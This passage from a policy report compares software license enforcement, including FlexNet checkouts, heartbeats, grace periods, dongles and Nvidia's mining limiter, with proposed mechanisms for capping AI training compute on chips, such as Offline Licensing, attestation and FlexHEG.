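The court granted a preliminary injunction on June 26, 2019. At that stage, it had to decide only whether Synopsys was likely to succeed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so its findings carry less weight than a judgment after trial. But they are still a fairly clear example of a customer getting around a host ID without forging anything.

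Virtual machines make copying even easier. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as software on a real one, and its owner can clone it along with any licenses stored inside. FlexNet therefore ties its protected license storage to the virtual machine's network address, a universally unique ID and, where available, a generation ID. If any of these changes, FlexNet treats the stored licenses as untrusted.

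The unique ID normally changes when someone clones a virtual machine, so this rule catches simple copying. It can also catch honest customers who move a virtual machine to new hardware, and Revenera gives them instructions for keeping the identifiers stable. The identifiers work better against careless copying than against a determined customer, because the customer administers the virtual machines.

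Publishers have stricter options. They can issue licenses that work only on physical machines, tie a license to a dongle (a small plug-in device with its own ID), or tie the license server to a Trusted Platform Module, a security component inside many computers. FlexNet has accepted the module's ID since version 11.15.0, but only on Windows. These options rely on hardware that the owner can't easily alter, as do most AI proposals.

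### Clocks set back

An expiry date is only as reliable as the machine's clock, which the customer can set. License managers usually can't prevent customers from changing the clock, so they look for evidence of it. In a support note for one of its products, IBM explains that the license manager checks the timestamps on certain operating system files. A file with a date in the future suggests that somebody has turned the clock back. Revenera's *clock windback detection with an flexnet embedded client* describes another method, in which the licensing software records the time and flags a problem if the clock later shows an earlier one.

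Both methods can produce false alarms. Esri's *The System Clock has been set back to the past* (2020), a support page for mapping software, explains that having future-dated files from another source, or setting the clock ahead by mistake and then correcting it, is enough to cause the error. Customers with permanent licenses can still start the software because they have no expiry date to evade.

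A false alarm that stopped 10,000 AI chips would waste a great deal of expensive computing time, while one on a license server is merely annoying. This is a good reason to limit the amount of use instead of setting an expiry date. FlexNet can do something similar with prepaid license-days. A customer buys a pool of days and might draw a five-day license for a laptop before a business trip. Use is unlimited during those five days, and the customer can't return unused days. The five-day license still has an expiry date, so it depends on a clock.

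### Offline Licensing, step by step

Offline Licensing gives a chip an allowance that it uses up. Two groups of researchers proposed the idea in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

A regulator would sign each license with its private key. The license is a small file that states which chip it is for, its own license number and how many clock cycles it permits. The chip then goes through these steps:

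1. When it starts, the chip looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own and checks that the license number is higher than any it has used before. It also rejects an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative number, and verifies the signature with the regulator's public key.
3. If the chip has no valid license, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.
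4. If it has one, it records the license number in secure memory and adds the permitted cycles to a counter.
5. The counter goes down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie's example license permits 10^15 clock cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at an assumed clock speed of 1.7 GHz. A faster clock would use up the license sooner.

Petrie designed these licenses to switch chips on or off for export controls, but a regulator could also use them to cap computation. An H100 can perform at most about 1.1 × 10^21 FP8 operations in 10^15 cycles. The regulator could therefore limit an operator with H100s to 10^25 FLOP by issuing roughly 9,000 licenses of 10^15 cycles each, as long as it knew which chips the operator had.

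This design puts the counter, the comparison and the halt inside one chip, and doesn't need a calendar or a network connection. A FlexNet server loses its count of the licenses in use when it restarts, but a chip under Offline Licensing has already recorded its current license as used, so if it loses power, the operator loses whatever was left on that license. If chip restarts came at random times, each would waste 3.4 days' worth of cycles on average. Operators whose chips restart often would want smaller licenses.

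The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the chip maker signs. A chip with secure boot won't start with firmware that lacks the maker's signature, so an operator can't simply substitute its own key. Rollback protection stops the operator from going back to an older version that has no license check. Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 has both protections and some secure memory, but it is unclear how much of that memory is free. Even with these protections, the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip.

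### Reusing a license

An operator that could reuse a license would have unlimited computation. The chip prevents this by recording the license number, but the operator must not be able to change that record. Standard flash memory is usually easy to write to from outside. Signing the record isn't enough, because the operator could save an old signed copy and restore it later. Cloned virtual machines cause a similar problem for software publishers, since a clone can bring back licenses that the original has already used or returned.

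Petrie's more secure option is to keep the record in eFuses, tiny parts of a chip that the chip can change once but never reverse. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused eFuse bits. If each license used one bit, 50 spare bits would last 340 days with 6.8-day licenses. Five years of continuous use would require licenses of more than 36 days. Larger licenses would use fewer bits, but a regulator that wanted to stop a chip might have to wait over a month for the current license to run out.

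For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a different method. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing new random data, and the regulator would sign a reply to that request, so an old reply wouldn't match. But the operator would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

### Using one license on several chips

The device ID has the same purpose as FlexNet's host ID, and it would fail in the same way if the owner could change it. Petrie therefore wants each chip to have a unique ID that is very difficult to modify. The operator must still be able to read the ID to request a license.

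Petrie is most concerned about attacks that an operator could easily repeat on thousands of chips. Changing a network address is this kind of attack, because it takes no more skill on the 11th computer than on the first. If changing a chip's ID required expensive equipment and a day of delicate work, an operator might manage it on a few chips, but the 10,000 chips in a large training run would take 10,000 days of work.

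### Losing the signing key

Anyone with the regulator's private key could issue valid licenses for every chip. FlexNet's old symmetric keys are the closest precedent among license managers, although attackers could guess that secret without having to steal it. Once outsiders could compute the keys, programs that accepted them could not distinguish counterfeit licenses from real ones.

Recovering from a leak would be slow. The regulator would need a new key, and the chip maker would have to update every chip's firmware with the matching public key. Operators benefiting from forged licenses would have little reason to install the update.

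Small licenses also make the key harder to protect. A chip that ran all year would need about 54 licenses of 6.8 days each, so a data center with 100,000 chips would need 5.4 million a year. The regulator would have to automate the signing and use its key constantly. Petrie suggests that each license could require signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved group, so that nobody could forge one with a single stolen key. The chip maker's key needs equal protection, because someone who had it could sign firmware that has no license check.

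### Stockpiling licenses

Petrie's licenses have no expiry date, so an operator could stockpile them for a time when the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Software publishers prevent this with expiry dates, but those work only if the customer's clock is right. Offline Licensing doesn't rely on a clock, so it has to deal with stockpiles another way.

FlexNet also lets a publisher issue a new license that cancels earlier ones for the same feature, but only once the customer installs it. Similarly, under Petrie's numbering, a chip that has used license 50 will reject licenses 1 to 49. But an operator with a stockpile would use its licenses in order, and nothing would force it to load number 50 early.

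Petrie proposes that regulators require attestation before they issue more licenses. The chip would sign a statement showing that it had used the earlier ones. This limits the stockpile to the size of the last batch. An operator with four unused licenses for each chip could still continue for about 27 days after the regulator cut it off. Smaller batches would shorten that time but leave honest operators with less protection if the regulator's systems failed.

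### Getting licensed chips into use

In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and a version with stronger hardware two to four years. The firmware work would probably be simpler than building the cryptocurrency mining restrictions that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip would only need to count cycles, while Nvidia's restrictions had to recognize a particular kind of computation.

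Chips that companies have already bought are harder to cover, because their owners would have to install an update that restricts the chips. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of a chip's warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Chip makers might cooperate if the licenses let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) have since taken up Offline Licensing for a much broader purpose. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they include it in a plan for a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting the training of AI models above a compute threshold. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready for deployment.

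Intel On Demand, which Intel introduced with a generation of server processors in 2023, let customers pay to activate functions already built into the processor. There is little public evidence on how well it sold. It is only a partial precedent for Offline Licensing, since a customer without a license still had a working processor. Under Offline Licensing, a chip without a license wouldn't compute at all, which would give the customer a much stronger reason to attack the license check.

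## Enforcing the limit while work is running

A checkout controls whether a program may start. But an engineering simulation can run for days and an AI training run for months, and the license server may crash or the network may fail in that time. The issuer has to decide in advance what the program should do if that happens. Stopping at once would let a broken server halt work the customer has paid for, while carrying on would let anyone who cuts the connection keep working without a license. License managers use timers as a compromise.

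### Heartbeats and timeouts

By default, a FlexNet program exchanges heartbeats with the license server every 120 seconds. If the server doesn't answer, the program tries to reconnect once a minute, up to five times, according to a Revenera support article. The program therefore runs out of attempts about five to seven minutes after losing contact. The publisher sets these numbers when it builds the program and can also turn reconnection off.

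The license server has a separate timer for programs that lose contact with it. For example, a laptop may crash with a license checked out while a colleague is waiting for one. The vendor daemon normally waits two hours after the connection breaks before it takes the license back. Revenera's *TIMEOUT* explains that the customer's administrator can shorten the wait, usually to no less than 15 minutes, but only if the publisher built this option into the program.

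Publishers tend to set this timer to a long interval. PTC's *Changing the Inactivity Timeout Parameter* gives a default of 120 minutes for the company's design software, which customers can change to anything from 20 minutes to infinity. In an older document, PTC says it raised the default from 20 minutes to 120 after first shipping Release 20.0, and that longer timeouts interrupt users less. Revenera warns that a short timeout can take a license away from someone who has only left their desk.

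The program's timer has to run out before the vendor daemon's. Suppose all 50 of a firm's licenses are in use and one program loses its connection. If the vendor daemon gives that license to someone else after 15 minutes, but the disconnected program keeps running for an hour, 51 people are working on 50 licenses. FlexNet's defaults avoid this, as long as the publisher has made the program stop after its last attempt to reconnect. An AI compute allowance pooled across many chips would need the same rule, so that a chip that loses contact stops before another chip can receive its share.

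### Three servers and a quorum

FlexNet customers can reduce the risk of an outage by running three license servers that exchange heartbeats. One of them, the master, grants licenses as long as at least two servers are running and in contact. Revenera's *Overview of Three-Server Redundancy* calls this minimum a quorum. A server that gets no reply from the others shuts down its vendor daemon.

This rule also protects the cap when the network splits. Suppose the license file allows ten users and a failed cable separates one server from the other two. If both sides kept granting licenses, 20 people could work at once. Because the isolated server stops, the total stays at ten. The drawback is that if two servers fail, nobody can get a license, even though the third still works.

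Revenera gives a formula for how long the servers wait before they shut down. The administrator chooses an interval between 0 and 120 seconds, and the wait in seconds is:

timeout = 3 × interval + (interval − 1)

The default interval of 20 gives 79 seconds, and the maximum gives 479, or just under eight minutes. On a crowded network, servers can miss heartbeats and stop licensing even though every machine is working. Revenera advises customers with this problem to choose a longer interval, which they can do without invalidating the license file's signature.

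Customers can also divide their licenses among independent servers. If two servers hold five licenses each and one fails, the customer can still use five. In both arrangements, a failure can reduce the number of licenses available but never increase it.

A limit on total computation would need more than FlexNet's redundant servers provide. Each FlexNet master writes its own log, so after a failure the usage history may be split between two machines. Redundant servers for a compute limit would have to agree on the running total before approving more work. Otherwise, a server that took over could grant the same chip-hours twice.

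### Borrowed licenses

If the publisher permits it, FlexNet lets engineers borrow a license to work where they can't reach a license server. While still connected, the user checks out a license and sets a return date, and the software writes a record of the loan on the user's computer. The program then uses that record to run offline. The server keeps the license checked out until the return date, or until the user returns it early if the publisher allows that.

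Borrowing is still part of FlexNet, according to Revenera's *Application Interface* (2026). The maximum loan varies by product. Safe Software's *License Borrowing* lists a maximum of 30 days for its data-conversion program FME Form, while PTC's *License Borrowing* lists a range of five minutes to ten days for PTC Modeler. Revenera's *Offline Borrowing with Built‑In License Count Compliance* describes a version meant to keep licenses counted on networks with no outside connection.

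FlexNet can do something similar with a dongle. While the dongle is plugged into the license server, anyone on the network can use its license. If an engineer takes the dongle home, the license goes with it, and that license is no longer available on the network.

A borrowed license and a grace period both let a disconnected program run, but only the borrowed license counts toward the firm's limit. If engineers borrow 10 of a firm's 50 licenses, the server has only 40 left to grant, so the firm stays within its limit however long the laptops are offline. With a grace period, the firm can exceed its limit. Offline Licensing works more like borrowing, because the issuer can subtract each license from the operator's limit before the chip starts.

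### When the license server is down

Computing centers publish notices when their license servers fail, which give some idea of how long a strict check can stop work. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *License Server Status* records that the academic license for StarCCM, a program for simulating fluid flow, was down for 83.5 hours, from midnight on November 27, 2017, to 11:30 a.m. on November 30. The center attributes the outage to license renewal and lists another renewal outage for the same program two months earlier. A spare server probably wouldn't have helped, since all the servers in a group depend on the same license.

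Of two other outages, one was much shorter and the other may have been much longer. *License servers down*, from Harvard's FAS Research Computing, reports 49 minutes of problems affecting Matlab, Gurobi and Mathematica. *License Issues for University of Auckland ANSYS users* (2025), from the New Zealand research computing provider NeSI, announced on April 8 that users could not check out licenses for Ansys simulation software. NeSI marked the problem as resolved on April 30, though service may have returned earlier.

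The same kind of outage would be expensive in an AI data center. If 10,000 chips stood idle for 83.5 hours, the operator would lose 835,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.7 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

Rare errors would also add up. Many large training runs need all their chips to work in step, so one chip that stops can interrupt the whole job. If the check wrongly stopped each chip only once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a false stop about every nine hours. Operators can restart a run from its latest saved copy, but they would still press hard for a lenient check.

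### Counting licenses in the job scheduler

Large computing clusters also use a scheduler, a program that decides what runs. Users submit jobs, and the scheduler starts each one when enough machines are free. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, can count software licenses in the same way. The *Licenses Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, gives an example in which an administrator configures Slurm with 100 Ansys licenses. A user submits a job that needs two, and Slurm marks 98 as free. If too few are free, the job waits in the queue.

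Refusing work this way loses no progress, because the job has not started. But Slurm counts only the licenses that users request through it. If someone runs Ansys without requesting a license through Slurm, or opens it on a desktop computer outside the cluster, Slurm's count doesn't change. The license server keeps its own count, which Slurm doesn't check. In a support ticket titled *Specify port number for remote FlexLM license server?*, SchedMD attributes this mostly to whether and how license vendors work with the software that runs large clusters. Customers have to write a script that copies the license server's count into Slurm.

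SchedMD's guide gives an example of what happens when the counts disagree. A company has 100 licenses and reserves 80 for a cluster, leaving 20 for use elsewhere. The script reports that 30 are in use, although Slurm hasn't given out any. Use elsewhere can account for 20 of them, but the other ten are unexplained, or have "gone rogue", as SchedMD puts it. Slurm then reduces the number available to new jobs from 80 to 70, and restores it to 80 when reported use falls to 20.

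Slurm's correction holds back waiting jobs, but it doesn't find the person using the ten licenses or take the licenses back. The script also runs only from time to time, so someone can take a license after Slurm decides to start a job but before the job checks one out. A user on SchedMD's mailing list pointed out in a 2022 thread, *remote license*, that jobs can still fail this way even when the counts are synchronized. Schrödinger's *Configuring Remote License Checking*, written for users of the company's chemistry software, claims only that checking through Slurm reduces such failures.

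A scheduler can keep starting jobs while the license server is down. During an outage at Purdue University, jobs started as usual but could not check out licenses for Matlab, Ansys and other programs. The university's *ECN license server outage* warned users that these jobs might exit with errors.

A scheduler could enforce a compute limit much as Slurm counts licenses. Before starting a job on 1,000 chips for up to 100 hours, it would subtract 100,000 chip-hours from the operator's allowance, then return whatever the job didn't use. This would keep the operator from exceeding the limit by accident. But the operator also runs the scheduler and can start work outside it, so the issuer would need a separate count from the chips. The issuer would also need a stricter rule than Slurm's for when the counts disagree, since computation missing from the scheduler's count might already have been used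 to train a model.

### Nvidia's vGPU licenses

The closest existing case to a running check on AI computation comes from Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides a physical graphics chip, or GPU, among several virtual machines and gives each a virtual GPU. Nvidia's software package for businesses, AI Enterprise, includes a version for computation. The sample status report in the package's documentation comes from a virtual machine running on H100 chips.

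A virtual machine requests a license when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. As of November 2026, Nvidia gives two grace periods:

| Situation | Full capability for | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine never obtained a license | 20 minutes | Computing performance falls to an idle level |
| A licensed virtual machine loses contact with the license server | 7 days by default | Performance falls until the machine regains a license |

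Full performance returns as soon as the virtual machine gets a license. The seven-day period is fixed for customers who use Nvidia's cloud licensing service. Customers who run their own license server can change it, so the party under the limit helps decide how long it may work without contacting the server.

Nvidia used to be stricter in at least one respect. Its *About GRID Licensing Reference* (copyright 2017–2023) lists CUDA, the software that programs use to run general computations on Nvidia's chips, as disabled on virtual GPUs until they acquire a license. The current grace periods are less disruptive for a customer whose license server is down.

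Faults still affect honest customers. Nvidia's list of known issues, updated in November 2026, includes licenses that stay checked out after someone forcibly powers off a virtual machine, and licensing that fails after a driver upgrade. A license stuck on a stopped machine makes the count too high, which keeps the customer under the cap but can deny a license to a legitimate user.

### Deployments without a software check

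Some vGPU products have no license check. Version 20.0 of Nvidia's licensing guide separates deployments where software enforces the license from those bound only by the license agreement. "Pass-through" gives a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine, and "bare metal" means programs run without a virtual machine.

| Deployment | Workstation graphics | Ordinary PC applications |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual GPU | Software | Software |
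| Pass-through, including Microsoft's and VMware's versions | Software | License agreement only |
| Bare metal | Software | License agreement only |

RemoteFX, an old Microsoft technology for sharing GPUs, is also bound only by the agreement. In all the agreement-only cases, the machine checks out no license and the customer doesn't need a license server. Nvidia's status tool still reports the product as licensed, so an inspector couldn't tell from that report whether the customer had paid.

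Nvidia checks the workstation license on bare metal, so it probably has a business reason for not checking licenses for ordinary applications. Those licenses may not be worth the trouble of enforcing.

The guide covers graphics products. For AI Enterprise, Nvidia describes software enforcement only on virtual machines that use its vGPU product for computation, and doesn't explain how the license binds customers who run the package on bare metal. Developers often train large models on whole physical GPUs, so Nvidia's check may be missing from the installations most like those used for large training runs. The check also protects the sale of a software package, whereas a compute limit would have to cover every program that used the chip.

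### How much computation fits into a grace period

The amount of computation an operator can perform during a grace period depends on the number of chips:

chip-hours = number of chips × length of the grace period in hours

If a compute limit copied Nvidia's seven-day default, an operator with 10,000 chips could disconnect them from the server and still run them for 1.68 million chip-hours. That is about 24 percent of the 7.0 million chip-hours that H100s need for 10^25 FLOP, assuming, as before, BF16 arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. The table also includes Nvidia's 20 minutes and 24 hours, when its graphics products slow down a second time if they still have no license.

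| Grace period | Chip-hours with 10,000 chips | Share of 10^25 FLOP | Share with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3,333 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 24 hours | 240,000 | 3.4% | 34% |
| 7 days | 1,680,000 | 24% | 240% |

With 100,000 chips, an AI developer could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about 70 hours, so the seven days would be enough to finish a model that the limit was supposed to prevent. By contrast, an engineering firm that keeps working through a week's outage gains at most a week's use of software it had mostly paid for.

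The issuer can also choose the excess it is willing to accept and use the formula to calculate the grace period. To keep the excess to at most one percent of 7.0 million chip-hours, the grace period could be no longer than seven hours for 10,000 chips or 42 minutes for 100,000. Seven hours would have covered the 49-minute outage at Harvard but not the 83.5 hours in Ohio, and 42 minutes would have covered neither. For large clusters, no single grace period both covers ordinary outages and keeps the excess small.

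These figures also assume that the operator gets only one grace period. If each loss of contact started a new one, the total could grow without limit. To prevent this, a chip would have to keep a permanent record of the grace time it had used, just as it would have to record used licenses under Offline Licensing.

One remedy is to count the grace period as part of the limit. With 10,000 chips and a limit of 7.0 million chip-hours, the issuer could grant 5.32 million and hold back the 1.68 million that the chips could use while disconnected. Even if the operator disconnected all of them for the full week, total use would stay within the limit. This doesn't work for 100,000 chips, because they could exceed the limit during the grace period alone.

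### Refusing, slowing or recording

When an operator reaches its limit or loses its license, the check can refuse the work, slow it down or just record it. FlexNet's license server refuses the 51st user on a 50-user license, while Nvidia slows a virtual machine that loses its license. A publisher can also have FlexNet serve uncounted licenses, which set no cap but let the customer log every request for later reports.

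Recording usage interrupts nobody, so it suits a publisher that can send a bill afterwards. IBM does much the same when it charges for a mainframe's monthly peak. But a report comes too late for someone who wants to prevent a model from being created, because the operator already has the model by then.

Slowing the chips disrupts work less than stopping them, because the work stays in memory and can resume when the license returns. But it limits the speed of computation, not the total. Nvidia gives no figure for its "idle level". If slowed chips still ran at five percent of their normal speed, 10,000 of them would do the work of 500, or 12,000 chip-hours a day, and reach 7.0 million chip-hours in about 19 months. A cluster of 100,000 would take less than two months. An issuer could use a slowdown to warn that the allowance is nearly gone, but the chips would eventually have to stop.

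If an operator must never exceed a limit, the only one of these responses that works is to refuse the computation before it runs. Offline Licensing does this, as long as the operator can't remove the check. If the server failed, an honest operator's chips could keep running until they used up the allowance they already held. One of Petrie's 6.8-day licenses lasts almost as long as Nvidia's seven-day grace period, but the license already counts against the operator's limit.

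Heartbeats are still necessary if the issuer also wants to be able to stop a run early, for example because a model turns out to be dangerous. The chips would then have to halt soon after losing contact, even if they had plenty of allowance left, and every server failure would again stop legitimate work. Enforcing a cap on total computation doesn't require the ability to stop runs early. An issuer that wants both could give operators large allowances in advance for ordinary use and require constant contact only for the few clusters it might have to stop within hours.

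## Protecting the check from the machine's owner

Grace periods, quorums and prepaid allowances work only if the check keeps running as the issuer designed it. The operator owns the machine and has the strongest reason to disable the check. Software publishers faced this problem before license servers existed. They have made checks slower and more expensive to remove, but never impossible to remove.

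### Why the owner has the advantage

In a FlexNet installation, the owner can interfere with the connection, the license server or the program itself.

A program usually reaches its license server over the owner's network, so the owner can intercept or imitate the messages. A publisher can make this harder by having the program put a new random number in each request and having the server sign its answer. The owner might instead replace the license server with one that grants every request. The program can reject answers from a fake server if only the genuine one has the signing key, but the genuine server also runs on the owner's machine, where the owner may be able to find the key.

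The program is the hardest part to defend, because a module inside it has to act on the server's refusal. An owner who alters that module can bypass the refusal without touching the server or the connection. Signing the server's answers doesn't prevent this, because the program itself checks the signatures.

An altered program is easy to copy, so one skilled attacker can remove the check for thousands of people who couldn't do it themselves.

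### Hardening the code

Publishers first tried to make the check hard to find. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. A publisher can also repeat the check in many places and have some parts of the program verify that nobody has changed the others.

These methods make the check harder to remove, and the attacker must redo at least some of the work for each new release. But an altered copy of last year's release keeps working. Hardening is therefore much more useful to a publisher whose customers want every update than for enforcing a limit that has to last for years.

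Obfuscation can't solve the problem in general. Ideally, anything that someone could efficiently work out from an obfuscated program's text, they could also work out efficiently just by running it. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program.

The proof uses two programs that share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*:

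- Program C returns *b* if its input is *a*, and returns 0 for any other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on *a*. D returns 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the text of both programs can give C to D, and D will return 1. This works however an obfuscator scrambles C, because the scrambled version must still return *b* for the input *a*. Someone with only the sealed boxes can't do this, since D needs a program's text as its input. They could try to guess *a*, but if it is 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. Until they guess correctly, C looks exactly like a program that always returns 0. Someone with the text can therefore learn something that they couldn't feasibly learn from the sealed boxes. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program with the same property.

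Cryptographers can still hide some simple functions, such as a password check, under certain assumptions, because the result doesn't apply to every program. The 2001 paper also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but their method is much too slow for practical software.

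Even a perfectly sealed program could not enforce a compute limit alone, because the machine's owner could still copy it or restore an earlier version, as owners can with virtual machines.

### Dongles

A dongle is a small plug-in device that can serve as a host ID. It holds a secret that ordinary software can't read, so someone who copied the program still needed the device to run it.

If a dongle only responds to a check, the program's own code still determines what happens next. In *MGE UPS Systems v. GE Consumer and Industrial* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described service software for backup power equipment. The software required a dongle with an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. According to the court, hackers had published ways online to defeat the dongle, after which people could use and copy the software without one.

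A publisher can do better by moving part of the program into the dongle, so that an owner who removes the check also loses something the program needs. But dongles are slow, so they can run only small pieces, and an attacker who works out what a piece does can rebuild it in software. AI chips have an advantage because the chip that would contain the check also does the arithmetic the operator wants, and no ordinary computer can do that arithmetic at a useful speed.

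### Secure processors

Some processors have an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. It protects code and data from the computer's operating system and, in principle, from its owner. A publisher could run the check there at nearly the processor's full speed, and the administrator could not simply edit it.

Intel's version, SGX, shows how difficult this is in practice. Ansari points to a series of flaws in it, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that security is only one priority in a high-performance processor and sometimes conflicts with the others. Researchers occasionally find serious flaws that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

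Small processors built only for security have a better record. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The devices are designed to protect keys and cryptographic operations, and they are much easier to enclose than an AI chip because they produce far less heat.

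### Running the software on the publisher's servers

The most effective response was to stop giving customers the program. If an engineer uses simulation software through a web browser, the program and the check both run on the publisher's machines. The engineer can still share an account with a colleague but has no copy of the program to alter. However, the customer has to send its designs to the publisher and can't work when the publisher's service is down.

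Cloud companies already enforce limits this way, and Ansari rates the method as currently deployable. A regulator could apply it to a developer with its own data centers only by requiring the developer to train on a cloud company's machines. The regulator would then have to check the cloud company instead.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia put a limit on graphics cards that its customers would own. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that drivers for the new GeForce RTX 3060, the software through which a computer controls the card, would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the card's mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to leave more cards for gamers, and it introduced a separate product line for miners at the same time.

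Nvidia's mining limit depended on more than the driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in startup software. Signatures were supposed to keep altered drivers off the card.

The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. By March 16, Nvidia had accidentally released a driver for developers that lacked the complete mining limiter. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the signature checks couldn't help because the driver was genuine and signed by Nvidia. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already downloaded it, and it had no expiry date. Some protection remained because the driver was for Windows, while large miners preferred Linux, and some of the other mining checks still worked.

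Nvidia extended the limiter anyway. Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have it from late May 2021, with a label on the box. Cards people already owned stayed unrestricted.

The later versions lasted longer, but *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022) reports that miners had partly or fully defeated all three by May 19, 2022. The limiter also recognized only certain calculations, so miners could mine other currencies at full speed or change the mix of work on a card.

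Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining on September 15, 2022. About four weeks later, users found that a new driver had removed the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes didn't mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti mining a similar currency went from 75 million calculations a second with the old driver to over 103 million with the new one.

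An AI compute limit that counted clock cycles would avoid some of these problems, but an accidental release could still defeat it. Any chip that accepts software signed by its maker will also accept faulty software that the maker signs by mistake, and an operator who has a faulty version can refuse later updates. Operators would also have more to gain from evading the limit. Smith put the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at around $5 a day, while an AI chip that rents for an assumed $2 an hour brings in $48 a day.

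### Attestation

With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 can already do this, using secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending this to a record of training. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine. They also sign a temporary key, which signs the code and data that the developer loads later. If the developer gives an auditor detailed logs, the auditor can compare them with the signed record.

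Attestation can show that a particular job ran as the developer claims, but the developer can still run other jobs without producing a record. It limits computation only if something else requires attestation, such as getting the next batch of licenses in Offline Licensing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also reported that, in early 2025, the confidential computing features behind this kind of attestation did not yet support jobs on several AI chips at once. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari rates attestation on existing commercial hardware as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no basic research. He thinks a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chips still requires research and development.

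An operator who has the chip can try to extract the secret key or disturb the chip while it checks its firmware. Extracting the key would probably do more damage than altering one chip, because whoever holds the key could sign false statements on any computer. The signatures would be valid, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as power use or two machines with the same identity, to detect the false statements. Petrie and Aarne think attestation may still be good enough for domestic regulation, since a company would have trouble hiding a major effort to attack its own chips. They are less confident in it between rival states.

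### Three designs for a meter on the chip

A meter on the chip would count all the computation, including jobs that the operator didn't declare. Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | How it works | Main advantage | What physical possession exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small security blocks | Thousands of blocks each check a license and control a piece of essential circuitry | Defeating one block doesn't free the chip | Blocks all over the chip, with no single sealed boundary around them |
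| Guarantee processor | A separate processor inside a sealed enclosure watches the AI chip | The designer can concentrate protection in one place | One boundary; an attacker who gets through it can reach everything inside |
| Existing performance counters | Extra logic compares the chip's own counters with a licensed maximum | Cheapest, because the counters already exist | Counters that firmware can reach and that engineers designed for debugging |

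The small blocks come from Petrie's design, which gives each one fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors per block is too few. Attackers can learn secrets from a circuit's power use or cause errors by disturbing it, and defenses against both take up extra space on the chip. Makers of payment terminals and smartcards have had to pay for that space.

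Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest design against an uncooperative operator. Someone who controlled the firmware might be able to defeat them without opening the chip. He suggests using the counters first to enforce domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies, and reserving the enclosed processor for international verification.

He rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D" because it is plausible but lacks working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and another four years would pass before enough chips had it.

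### The FlexHEG guarantee processor

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", a design that seals each AI chip, its memory and a small guarantee processor inside an enclosure. In the stronger version, all data entering or leaving the enclosure has to pass through the guarantee processor, so that processor can count the computation, compare it with a rule and block the chip.

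Guarantee processors in different enclosures would exchange encrypted, signed messages, so they could add up the work of a training run across thousands of chips. The developer could then prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fast links to neighboring chips would take the equivalent of 3 percent of its computing power. Encrypting the traffic to its memory would take another 11 percent, though placing the memory inside the enclosure could avoid this. They suggest that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent normally, and about 5 percent if regulation required it.

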